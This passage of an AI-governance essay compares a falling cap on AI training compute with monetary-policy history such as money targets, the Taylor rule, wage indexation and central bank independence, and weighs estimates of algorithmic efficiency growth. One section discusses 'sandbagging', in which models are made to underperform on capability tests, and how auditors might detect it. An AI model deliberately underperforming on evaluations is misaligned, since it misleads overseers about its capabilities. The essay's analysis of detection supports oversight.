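| United States, 1982 | 2.5–5.5 | 8.5 |
| Britain, 1980–81 | 7–11 | 19 |
| Britain, 1981–82 | 6–10 | 13 |
| Britain, 1982–83 | 5–9 | 11 |
| Britain, 1983–84 | 4–8 | 10 |
| West Germany, 1975 | 8 | 10 |
| West Germany, 1978 | 8 | 11 |
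| Germany, 1992 | 3.5–5.5 | 9 |

The Federal Reserve missed its target for money growth in all three years, twice in one direction and once in the other. Inflation still fell, from more than 14 percent in the spring of 1980 to less than 4 percent at the end of 1982, but bringing it down caused a severe recession. Friedman complained that money growth had become more erratic, so the episode was not a fair test of his rule.

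Changes in velocity would have been a problem for his rule too. M1 velocity had risen by about 3 percent a year for three decades, but in 1982 it fell by about 5 percent. Falling interest rates made people more willing to hold money, and a change in the law had let banks nationwide pay interest on checking accounts from 1981, so M1 now included some savings. If the Federal Reserve had held M1 growth to 4 percent and velocity had fallen as much as it did, total spending would have shrunk in the middle of a recession. The Federal Reserve began to put less emphasis on M1 in October 1982.

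In Britain, ministers replaced the target ranges for the third and fourth years with higher ones, 8–12 percent and 7–11 percent, and money growth was then within them. Inflation fell from nearly 22 percent in May 1980 to less than 5 percent in 1983. Anyone who looked only at sterling M3 would have thought policy far too loose, even though high interest rates and a strong pound were driving firms out of business. The government suspended the target in 1985.

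The Bundesbank missed its targets in about half the years up to 1998, but it remained one of the most trusted central banks in the world. It worked out each target in public from its assumptions about output, acceptable inflation and velocity, and explained its misses. It kept that trust despite the misses because people judged it by inflation, which averaged about 3 percent. A body in charge of a compute cap would find this hard to copy, because outsiders have no comparable figure for effective compute that could reassure them a missed target did no harm.

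The velocity of money in the United States swung by about eight percentage points in a year, which ended the experiment. If planners expect computing efficiency to triple in the first year and it grows sixfold instead, effective compute will be 100 percent above target at the end of that year.

### Estimates of efficiency growth

The most widely used estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It covers only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023, so it predates "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range, a factor of 2 to 6 each year. A later calculation with updated data widened the 95 percent interval for the factor of 3 to between 1.5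 and 64, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by a member of the research organisation Epoch AI.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. They first combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared Llama models, made by Meta, that differed in size but shared a training recipe. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The answer is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range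 is 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a simpler approach. For each of a dozen or so capability levels, its author identified the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the required compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that some of the lines rest on too few models to be reliable. The author expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

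A commenter on the longer version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the high estimates came from two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author excluded them and got 16× and 44× per year, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that 3× per year was too low for what the post measured.

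It measured "catch-up", which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown that a capability is possible, may be slower. Catch-up is probably the more relevant rate in the first years of a cap at 10^24 FLOP, because developers have already trained stronger models with more compute than that.

Newer estimates have not settled the matter. The Epoch AI review gives a guess of 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and notes that this guess might change from one day to the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. The paper dates from October 2026, but it should carry less weight here than its date suggests, because its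 main source measures the compute needed to run a model, which a training cap does not limit.

### How far the cap would drift

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year but the cap is based on a factor of 3, effective compute after t years is (g/3)^t times its target. The table applies this formula to the running example.

| Actual yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute after three years, relative to target | Cap that would have met the target in year three (FLOP) | Years until the correct cap is 10^22 FLOP |
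|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | one-eighth | 3.0 × 10^23 | 11.4 |
| 2.5x | 0.6 times | 6.4 × 10^22 | 5.0 |
| 3x | equal | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 6x | 8 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 |
| 10x | 37 times | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2.0 |
| 16x | about 150 times | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.7 |
| 60x | 8,000 times | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 |

At 6x, a central estimate from a careful study, developers would have eight times as much effective compute as intended. Every rate in the table lies within some published range, so a fixed schedule written today would be partly a guess. A planner could add a safety margin by using the higher estimates, but no reasonable margin covers all of them.

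Even a schedule with the right average rate would be wrong for years at a time, because progress comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. A cap that fell smoothly would come down too fast before such a discovery and be far too high soon after it.

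### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

All these estimates come from years without a cap, and the cap itself could make them wrong. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. This happened in Britain under "the corset", a 1970s scheme that penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks responded by helping their customers lend to one another in ways that did not count as deposits, which made sterling M3 look restrained. When the government abolished the scheme in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks, and sterling M3 jumped.

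Developers under a cap could do something similar through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The Epoch AI review cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of its larger teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. MIRI's draft agreement lets people keep using models trained before it takes effect, including those above 10^24 FLOP. A developer could therefore obey the cap and still benefit from an older model trained with a hundred times as much compute. Even a cumulative count would leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation probably cannot take the small model beyond the large one, so this loophole matters most at the start and closes as the best old models become ordinary.

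The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasts can fail when policy changes, because relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. This is what went wrong with the tax credit in Kydland and Prescott's simulation. The compute used for the largest AI training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A cap would end that growth for anyone who obeyed it, and efficiency might then grow more slowly.

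### Whether a cap would slow efficiency growth

The best reason to expect a slowdown is that some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs at different scales. According to the Epoch AI review, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, and extending the trend to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from a few old ones, whose benefit grew as developers used more compute. Under a cap this benefit would stop growing, and it might shrink as the cap fell, in which case each cut would reduce capability by more than C(t) × A(t) implies.

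However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also left out post-training. The reviewer adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

A cap might also slow progress by depriving researchers of the compute they need for experiments. Barnett tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and worked out from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. Nine took a negligible amount, and many of those were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with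 eight chips.

He then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under strict caps. Limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100. Training GPT-2 took on the order of 10^21 FLOP, and the cap in the running example takes about six years to fall that low. That cap would interfere with research even less because it applies to each training run, whereas Barnett added up all the experiments in a paper.

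The published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the true requirements may have been higher, but researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5 times a year, and if that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Barnett accepts that a cap near that level could then slow progress, but thinks scarcity might push researchers towards methods that suit small models.

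On this evidence, a cap would probably do little to slow research at first, although it might remove the extra gains that came with scale. Planners should not assume that efficiency will grow more slowly just because there is a cap.

### The European Union's emissions cap

The EU already has a cap that falls by law. Since 2013, its Emissions Trading System has set a single limit on the carbon dioxide that power stations and factories across the EU may emit, and the limit shrinks by a set number of permits each year. A 2009 directive fixed the yearly cut at 1.74 percent of the average limit for 2008–12. A 2018 law raised the cut to 2.2 percent from 2021, and a 2023 law raised it to 4.3 percent from 2024 and 4.4 percent from 2028.

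Legislators changed the schedule twice in fourteen years, making it steeper both times. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that governments will always relax a cap once it hurts, although legislators did sometimes loosen the cap temporarily. In 2023, for instance, the EU brought forward the sale of some permits to help pay for replacing Russian gas.

The EU also had to intervene between changes to the schedule. When emissions fell in the recession after 2008, companies were left with about two billion spare permits, and the price dropped below 5 euros. The EU postponed the sale of 900 million permits and later added what is in effect a feedback rule to its fixed schedule. Since 2019, a reserve has automatically held permits back when the surplus is too large.

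Compute planners could not wait as long as the EU did to change their rate. The EU first changed its rate nine years after the original directive, and again five years later. If a compute cap assumed that efficiency would triple each year and efficiency instead grew sixfold each year, effective compute would be 32 times its target after five years and 512 times after nine. The EU can also measure emissions directly, so it knew about its surplus as the surplus grew.

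### Where the schedule runs out

At the rates in the 2023 law, the EU's limit reaches zero around 2039. A compute cap that falls to a third of its level each year never reaches zero, but it eventually becomes too low for anyone to enforce. It would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2, years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. They would need about a week for 10^22. Those figures assume that the chips run at full speed, but at 40 percent of full speed the smaller run would still take only 18 days.

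The draft agreement would monitor clusters larger than sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers. MIRI concedes that even clusters of this size are probably too small to monitor reliably. Monitors might discover a secret training run that lasted two years but would probably miss one that lasted a week. MIRI also chose 10^22 FLOP as the level at which training must be declared because hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. A cap that kept falling below that level would eventually make some of them criminals. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the correct cap reaches 10^22 FLOP in 2.6 years.

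A slower decline would postpone this. Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency growth sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold need fall. For example, if better defences let society tolerate 1.5 times as much effective compute each year, the cap could halve each year and would take 6.6 years to reach 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler also expect a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators learn which models are harmless. But a government that fixes its schedule in advance has to count on these improvements before they happen, and if they do not happen, it has just chosen a looser cap.

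Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, think governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, for instance by using the strongest models for defence. They expect the largest investors to stay ahead even as smaller ones become more capable, because better methods help both. A cap weakens this defence because it holds back the largest investors, while people who hide a few servers can keep using every improvement.

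The alternative is to slow the growth of efficiency itself. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months, and that controls on compute would probably fail once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. MIRI's draft would limit monitored training runs to methods that existed before the agreement. If that worked, A(t) would stay close to 1 in legal runs, and the cap would hardly have to fall. Governments would have to police ideas as well as chips. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but he accepts that this would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

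## Tying the cap to measured progress

A government that doubts its forecast of efficiency growth could write into law a formula that adjusts the cap according to measured growth. Central banks have a well-known formula of this kind for setting interest rates. Economists have studied it for three decades, including how it performs when the measurements are late or wrong.

### The Taylor rule

By the early 1990s, research on monetary rules had largely moved on from a constant growth rate for money. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, summarised a comparison of nine economic models. Central banks in these models kept prices and output steadier if they adjusted interest rates in response to prices and output themselves, instead of to the money supply or the exchange rate. He offered a representative formula for the federal funds rate, at which American banks lend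 to one another overnight:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2.

Here r is the interest rate, p is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. The 2 in the brackets is the inflation target, and the last 2 is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that suits an economy on target. With inflation at 2 percent and output on trend, the formula gives 4 percent. If inflation is 4 percent and output is 1 percent above trend, it gives 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5 percent. The interest rate rises by more than inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and spending slows.

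The formula closely matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992, except when the Fed eased policy after the 1987 stock-market crash. Taylor still did not want officials to follow it mechanically. He wrote that operating a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer", and suggested that Fed staff add the formula's result to the briefing papers for each meeting.

Taylor's main example was the oil shock of 1990. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46 within three months, and the formula, read literally, required higher interest rates. But the price of oil for delivery at the end of 1991 had risen by only about $4, so traders evidently expected the shock to pass. Taylor therefore thought raising rates would have been a mistake. In a later paper, he acknowledged that the line between rules and discretion is hard to draw in practice, and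 suggested that central banks report more fully on how they use rules.

Officials who set a compute cap have less reason than central bankers to ignore a sudden change. A rise in oil prices can reverse, but a better training method remains available once researchers have found it. If measured efficiency jumps and then drops again, the most likely explanation is that the first measurement was wrong.

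### Dividing by last year's gain

The simplest equivalent for a compute cap is to divide last year's cap by last year's measured gain in efficiency:

C(t) = C(t − 1) / G(t − 1).

G(t − 1) is the factor by which efficiency grew from t − 2 to t − 1, the latest year with complete results. Suppose the law spreads each cut evenly over the year, so the cap keeps falling as efficiency rises. In the running example, efficiency had been tripling each year. It now grows tenfold a year for three years, then goes back to tripling.

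| Year | True efficiency | Fixed schedule: cap (FLOP) | Fixed schedule: effective compute relative to target | Indexed cap (FLOP) | Indexed cap: effective compute relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^24 | 1 | 10^24 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 11 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 37 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 37 | 3.3 × 10^20 | 1 |

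Both caps do equally badly in the first year, because the index still reflects the old rate. From the second year, the indexed cap falls tenfold each year, as fast as efficiency rises, so the excess stays at 3.3 times. That excess disappears a year after efficiency growth slows. Under the fixed schedule, the excess reaches 37 times after three years and stays there.

A shorter lag would reduce the remaining error. If the index runs L years behind, effective compute settles at (10/3)^L times its target, which is about 1.8 with a six-month lag and 1.35 with a three-month lag. But more frequent updates require more precise measurements. If efficiency triples each year, a 20 percent measurement error does little harm with annual updates. With quarterly updates, efficiency rises only 32 percent between measurements, and the same error is more than half of that gain.

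Indexing also makes the cap unenforceable sooner. In this example, the indexed cap falls below 10^22 FLOP midway through the third year, when the fixed schedule still allows about six times as much. The indexed cap is set at the right level, but inspectors may no longer be able to find the runs that exceed it.

### Growth rates and levels

The table assumes perfect measurement. If the evaluators make a mistake, a rule that divides by each year's growth never corrects it. Central banks face the same choice between targeting inflation and targeting the price level. Suppose a bank aims for 2 percent inflation and gets 4 percent one year. Under an inflation target, it aims for 2 percent again the next year, and prices permanently stay about 2 percent above their original path. Under a price-level target, it aims for roughly zero inflation to bring prices back to that path.

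Suppose that efficiency triples every year, but evaluators report a doubling in the first year and the correct figure afterwards. The growth rule sets the cap at 5 × 10^23 FLOP after one year, when it should be 3.3 × 10^23. Every later cap, and therefore effective compute, is also 1.5 times too high. If evaluators instead understated each year's gain by 10 percent, effective compute would be about 1.7 times its target after five years. Errors that are as often too high as too low partly cancel out, but the total error still tends to grow. If each error is typically a factor of 1.5, the total is typically a factor of 2.25 after four years and 3.4 after nine.

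A rule that uses the level of efficiency does not have this problem. It sets

C(t) = C(0) / A(t),

where A(t) is the latest estimate of efficiency relative to the base year. In the example, evaluators find in the second year that efficiency is nine times its original level, and the cap drops to 1.1 × 10^23, where it should be. The price is a sharp cut, from 5 × 10^23 in a single year, and developers who planned around the earlier number would have reason to complain. The correction also comes too late for any model trained in the meantime.

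A level index is hard to build because models soon score close to full marks on the tests in use when the cap began, and evaluators have to replace them. If evaluators then measure each year's progress on new tests and multiply the results together, they have a growth index, and its errors accumulate. One solution is to keep a reference model from the base year. Each year, evaluators would train a series of models with current methods and find the smallest training run that produces a model matching the reference. The compute used in that run would be the new cap. Evaluators could only use methods they knew about, though, so a developer with better unpublished methods would still get more out of the cap than intended.

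### Which gains should lower the cap

In the 1970s, many contracts raised wages automatically with prices, and economists asked whether they should. Gray (1976), in *Wage indexation*, and Fischer (1976), in *Wage-indexation and macro-economic stability* (published as an article in 1977), found that the answer depends on why prices have risen.

Suppose the central bank issues too much money and prices rise by 10 percent. With full indexation, wages also rise by 10 percent, so real wages and employment do not change. Now suppose prices rise because productivity has fallen. Firms can afford to keep all their workers only if real wages fall. Full indexation prevents this, so output falls more than it needs to. Gray therefore concluded that wages should be fully indexed to prices if all shocks are monetary, and only partially indexed if they are real. If both kinds occur, the best degree of indexation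 is a weighted average of the two. With indexation of one-half, for example, wages would rise by 5 percent when prices rise by 10 percent.

Danziger (1981), in *On Optimal Wage Indexation When Shocks Are Real*, showed that the case for partial indexation depends on how Gray's model describes a real shock. If productivity changes in a different way, the best response can be full indexation, none at all, more than full, or even a cut in wages when prices rise. Danziger considered the right degree of indexation for actual labour markets an empirical question.

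For a compute cap, the corresponding question is why the index has risen.

| What has changed | Likely effect on a capability index | What the cap should do |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Rises | Fall in proportion |
| Better fine-tuning or tools for new models | Rises | Fall in proportion, if the gain extends to dangerous tasks |
| Tuning models to do well on the tests | Rises | Stay as it is |
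| Cheaper ways to run a finished model | Little or none | Stay as it is, unless more copies mean more danger |
| Better defences, such as faster repair of software flaws | None | Fall more slowly |

A legislature could handle this mixture as Gray did, by letting the cap follow only part of each measured gain. If the cap followed 80 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, a tripling of efficiency would lower it by a factor of 3^0.8, or about 2.4. If efficiency tripled every year and the whole gain turned out to be dangerous, effective compute would be nearly twice its target after three years. Separating dangerous gains from harmless ones is better where evaluators can do it. The best indexation rule in *Wage Indexation, Supply Shocks, and Monetary Policy* likewise distinguishes monetary from real shocks instead of applying one fraction to both.

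Defences then need their own term. If D(t) is the effective compute that society can tolerate relative to the base year, the cap becomes C(0) × D(t) / A(t). If efficiency triples and better defences raise the tolerable level by 20 percent, the cap falls by a factor of 2.5. If D(t) falls because more people become able to misuse a model, the formula gives the equivalent of Danziger's "more than full" indexation. But nobody has a good measure of D(t), and a model that gets better at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. It seems safer to index the cap fully to dangerous capabilities and to decide any allowance for defences separately and publicly.

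Later research found that delay matters as much as the type of shock. Jadresic (1996), in *Wage Indexation and Macroeconomic Stability*, modelled contracts that follow past inflation, as real ones do, and found that they tend to destabilise output after both monetary and real shocks. A lagged compute index can also do worse than a fixed schedule. Suppose efficiency grows ninefold in one year, not at all in the next, then ninefold again, for an average of a tripling each year. Effective compute reaches three times its target in the fast years under both the lagged index and a fixed schedule based on tripling. In the other years, the fixed schedule returns it to target, while the index cuts the cap ninefold just as progress stops, and effective compute falls to a third of its target. The index is therefore worth having if changes in the rate of progress last longer than the lag.

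### What officials knew at the time

Taylor compared his formula with actual policy, but he used statistics that officials did not have when they made their decisions. Statisticians revise their estimates of output long after a quarter ends, and trend output is always an estimate. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, recalculated the rule from the Fed staff's forecasts at the time. He concluded in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001) that the resulting recommendations differed considerably from those based on revised data.

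The working paper, Orphanides (1997), reports that the difference between the two sets of recommendations for 1987 to 1992 had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached almost 2 points. Revisions within a year of the decision had a standard deviation of 0.67 points. By comparison, the actual quarterly change in the interest rate had a standard deviation of only 0.54 points. Predicting no change each quarter would have come closer to the Fed's decisions than using the rule with the Fed's confidential forecasts.

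Revised data can also lead people to explain policy choices that were never made. In the revised data, the Fed seemed to have kept interest rates below the rule in 1992, and some observers thought it was helping an economy held back by financial problems. But in the data available in 1992, rates were above the rule all year, because the recovery looked much weaker then than it did after the revisions.

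Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, extended this work to the 1970s and questioned whether the rule would have served the Fed well in that decade. Some rules can still be useful with real-time data. In a later paper, Orphanides tested another simple rule on the data and forecasts available since the early 1990s, and found that the Fed had persistently departed from it only during what he calls its policy error after the pandemic. Gavin and Mandal (2001), of the St. Louis Fed, describe a period for which real-time data gave a more sensible picture than the revised data, which wrongly implied that policy had been too tight.

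A law that indexes a compute cap should therefore say which version of the data counts. It would probably be fairest to judge each training run by the cap in force when it began, and to use revised estimates only for later caps. That way, a correction to old data would not put a developer in violation for a run that complied with the cap when it began.

### Revisions to measures of AI progress

Measures of AI progress change too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50 percent success. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less. The mistake had therefore exaggerated growth. If the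 correction cut a recent model's horizon by 20 percent and left an early model's unchanged, the original growth factor between the two was 1.25 times the corrected one, and a cap tied to it would have fallen too far.

This is a modest revision compared with those Orphanides found. METR (2026) put the growth in time horizons at about sixfold in nine months, and at that pace a 20 percent revision equals about five weeks of progress. The uncertainty remaining after the correction is larger. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times the central estimate, a gap of about four months of progress. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

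Such an index would be hard to maintain. The January 2026 update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated already, meaning the best models were close to exceeding what it could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that results may arrive some time after a model's release, or not at all. A treaty body could require prompt testing, but it would still need a steady supply of harder tasks.

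The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of Ho and colleagues' common scale, handles new tests better. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses item response theory, a technique from education for comparing students who have sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Its *FAQ* notes that a model's score may therefore change even if nobody retests it. To keep the scale steady, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* includes a rough plan to maintain those values as Epoch AI adds benchmarks.

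These revisions are useful for a level index because new evidence can correct old mistakes, but they could still change a cap substantially. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a difference of d points corresponded to a factor of e^(d/0.168) in training compute, so a revision of 0.05 points, or about two months of progress, would change the cap by about 35 percent.

Time horizons and capability scores also measure what finished models can do, which depends on training compute as well as efficiency. A working cap would make it easier to separate their effects. The best new models trained at the cap should score no higher than the best models that the original cap allowed. If they score d points higher, the cap needs to fall by a further factor of e^(d/0.168). But this test would give developers a strong reason to make their models score badly.

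### Compute shares adjusted by capability

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) addresses that problem without using a falling cap. It suggests requiring leading American developers to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25 percent on published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety research minimum might start at 5 percent while regulators find out how much the published research also improves capabilities.

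Government would measure the capabilities of the best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the two minimums accordingly. The measure could resemble Epoch's index, with some private benchmarks that developers cannot prepare for. The proposal is a feedback rule without its central number, which is how far the minimums should move for a given change in the measure. Unlike a cap, it would still let a developer train a very large model by spreading the work over a long enough period, but the developer would have less compute for the experiments that improve algorithms.

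AI Futures Project recognises that companies might make their models underperform on purpose, which is called "sandbagging". It suggests that auditors fine-tune a model on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. Automated auditors would also review all of a company's AI research for signs that it had trained a model to do badly. The group thinks this would probably catch sandbagging. That seems plausible for auditors with employee-level access, as the proposal intends, but much less so for foreign inspectors whom a government keeps at a distance. Under an indexed cap, companies could also hide methods that reduce the compute a model needs, and fine-tuning a finished model would not reveal how little compute its successor might need.

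The group acknowledges that fixed percentages gain most of their time while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when AI research is largely automated and the danger is greater. Under another of its options, which needs no capability score, companies could use AI in their AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit would slow fast progress more than slow progress, but it would not hold capability at a fixed level, since the permitted models would keep improving.

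The group would prefer to limit risk itself, if governments could run such a system well. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the law might require that danger to stay below, say, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could then gain more freedom by using safer methods, which neither a cap nor a compute share rewards. But the group considers this system "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" because the assessments are subjective. Officials could use a harsh assessment to punish a company they disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor was biased. Companies would also press assessors to find their models safe. Limits on compute apply to every leading company alike, and breaches are easier to prove.

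An indexed cap keeps most of that protection. A government could still choose tests that make progress look slow, or drop a benchmark just before the cap was due to fall. But it would have to relax the cap for every developer at once, and outsiders could recalculate the cap from the published scores.

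## Handing the cap to an independent expert body

Even with an indexed cap, somebody has to replace tests that have become too easy for models and decide whether to believe a surprising score. If ministers do this themselves, developers will lobby them, and rivalry with other countries will tempt them to loosen the cap. Rich countries had a similar worry about inflation, and by the end of the 1990s most had given control of interest rates to central banks whose leaders ministers could not instruct or easily dismiss.

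### Conservative officials and performance contracts

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who minds inflation more than the public does. The argument adds unpredictable shocks to the inflation-bias model. Output is now

y = yn + b(π − πe) + ε,

where ε is a supply shock, negative when harvests fail or oil runs short. Workers and employers agree wages before they know ε, and the bank chooses inflation afterwards. Its best choice satisfies

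b[b(π − πe) + ε − k] + aπ = 0.

Shocks average out to zero, so people expect inflation of bk/a, just as they did without shocks. Substituting this for πe gives

π = bk/a − bε/(a + b²).

The term bk/a is the bias, which raises prices without any benefit. The other term is useful because after a bad shock the bank lets inflation rise a little, so output falls by only a/(a + b²) of the shock.

Now let the government appoint somebody whose own dislike of inflation is w, a larger number than a. The bias falls to bk/w, but the response to shocks also weakens, to bε/(w + b²). Society still judges the results by a. If σ² is the variance of the shocks, society's expected loss is lowest when

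σ²(w − a)/(w + b²)³ = ak²/w³.

The left side is the harm from making the official slightly more conservative, and so less responsive to shocks. The right side is the benefit from a smaller bias. When w equals a, the left side is zero, so a little extra conservatism always helps. When w is very large, the right side shrinks faster than the left, so an official who ignores output entirely is never ideal. Rogoff's ideal official puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

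Carl Walsh found a way to avoid the trade-off in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995). His official shares the public's preferences but loses an amount c, in pay or job security, for every percentage point of inflation. The condition becomes

b[b(π − πe) + ε − k] + aπ + c = 0.

If the government sets c equal to bk, the penalty cancels the bank's temptation to inflate. People then expect no inflation, and the bank chooses π = −bε/(a + b²), which is the full response to shocks without the bias. A constant penalty works because the temptation is the same size whatever the shock. The table uses the earlier numbers (b = 1, k = 2, a = 0.5) and assumes that a typical shock is 2 percent of output.

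| Official | Average inflation (%) | Typical swing in output (%) | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's preferences (w = 0.5) | 4 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| Minds inflation four times as much (w = 2) | 1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Shares the public's preferences, under Walsh's contract | 0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Economists saw West Germany's Bundesbank as the closest example of Rogoff's conservative official, and New Zealand's central bank as the closest to Walsh's contract. Under a 1989 law, the New Zealand bank's governor agreed on an inflation target with the finance minister and could lose the job for missing it.

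In the capacity game, Rogoff's remedy is an official who counts the harm from relaxing the cap at 1.5 times society's figure. Once developers have built spare data centres, the official weighs a gain of 14 against a harm of 15 and keeps the cap. Developers foresee this and don't build them. The drawback is that the official is also too slow to relax the cap when tests show that it is stricter than it needs to be. Without spare capacity, relaxing it brings a gain of 4, so society would want to relax it as soon as the harm fell below 4, but the official waits until the harm is below about 2.7.

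Rogoff's central banker responds too weakly to shocks in either direction, whereas a cautious cap-setter is slow only to act on good news, which seems a better fault in this job. But finding such a person may be harder than it was for central banks, because many of the people who understand the largest training runs learned about them at the companies a cap would restrict, and may own shares in those companies.

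### Choosing the goal and choosing the instrument

A central bank with goal independence chooses its own target, such as 2 percent inflation or zero. If it has only instrument independence, elected politicians choose the target and the bank decides how to reach it, mainly by setting interest rates. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer drew this distinction in a paper for the conference volume that Fuhrer edited, *Goals, Guidelines, and Constraints Facing Monetary Policymakers* (1994). They thought central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence.

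McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, proposed such an arrangement for the United States. Congress would name a price index, and the Federal Reserve would have the technical task of keeping it roughly constant. He argues for independence because cheaper credit raises output and employment within two or three months, but inflation follows one or two years later. A policymaker who needs approval soon will therefore loosen credit too much, and the bias grows with impatience. Relaxing a compute cap follows the same pattern, since developers can sell better models within months but the harm may take years to appear.

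If governments fixed the permitted level of effective compute and left experts to estimate efficiency, as in the treaty modeled on Irving Fisher's approach, the experts would formally have only instrument independence. But two of the published estimates of annual efficiency growth, 2.5-fold and 16-fold, lead to caps more than 250-fold apart after three years. Experts could pick any cap in that range and still claim to be pursuing the governments' goal. Central bankers who disagree about past inflation, by contrast, can look it up. Unless the treaty also specifies how to measure efficiency, the experts will in practice choose the goal as well.

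### Whether independence lowers inflation

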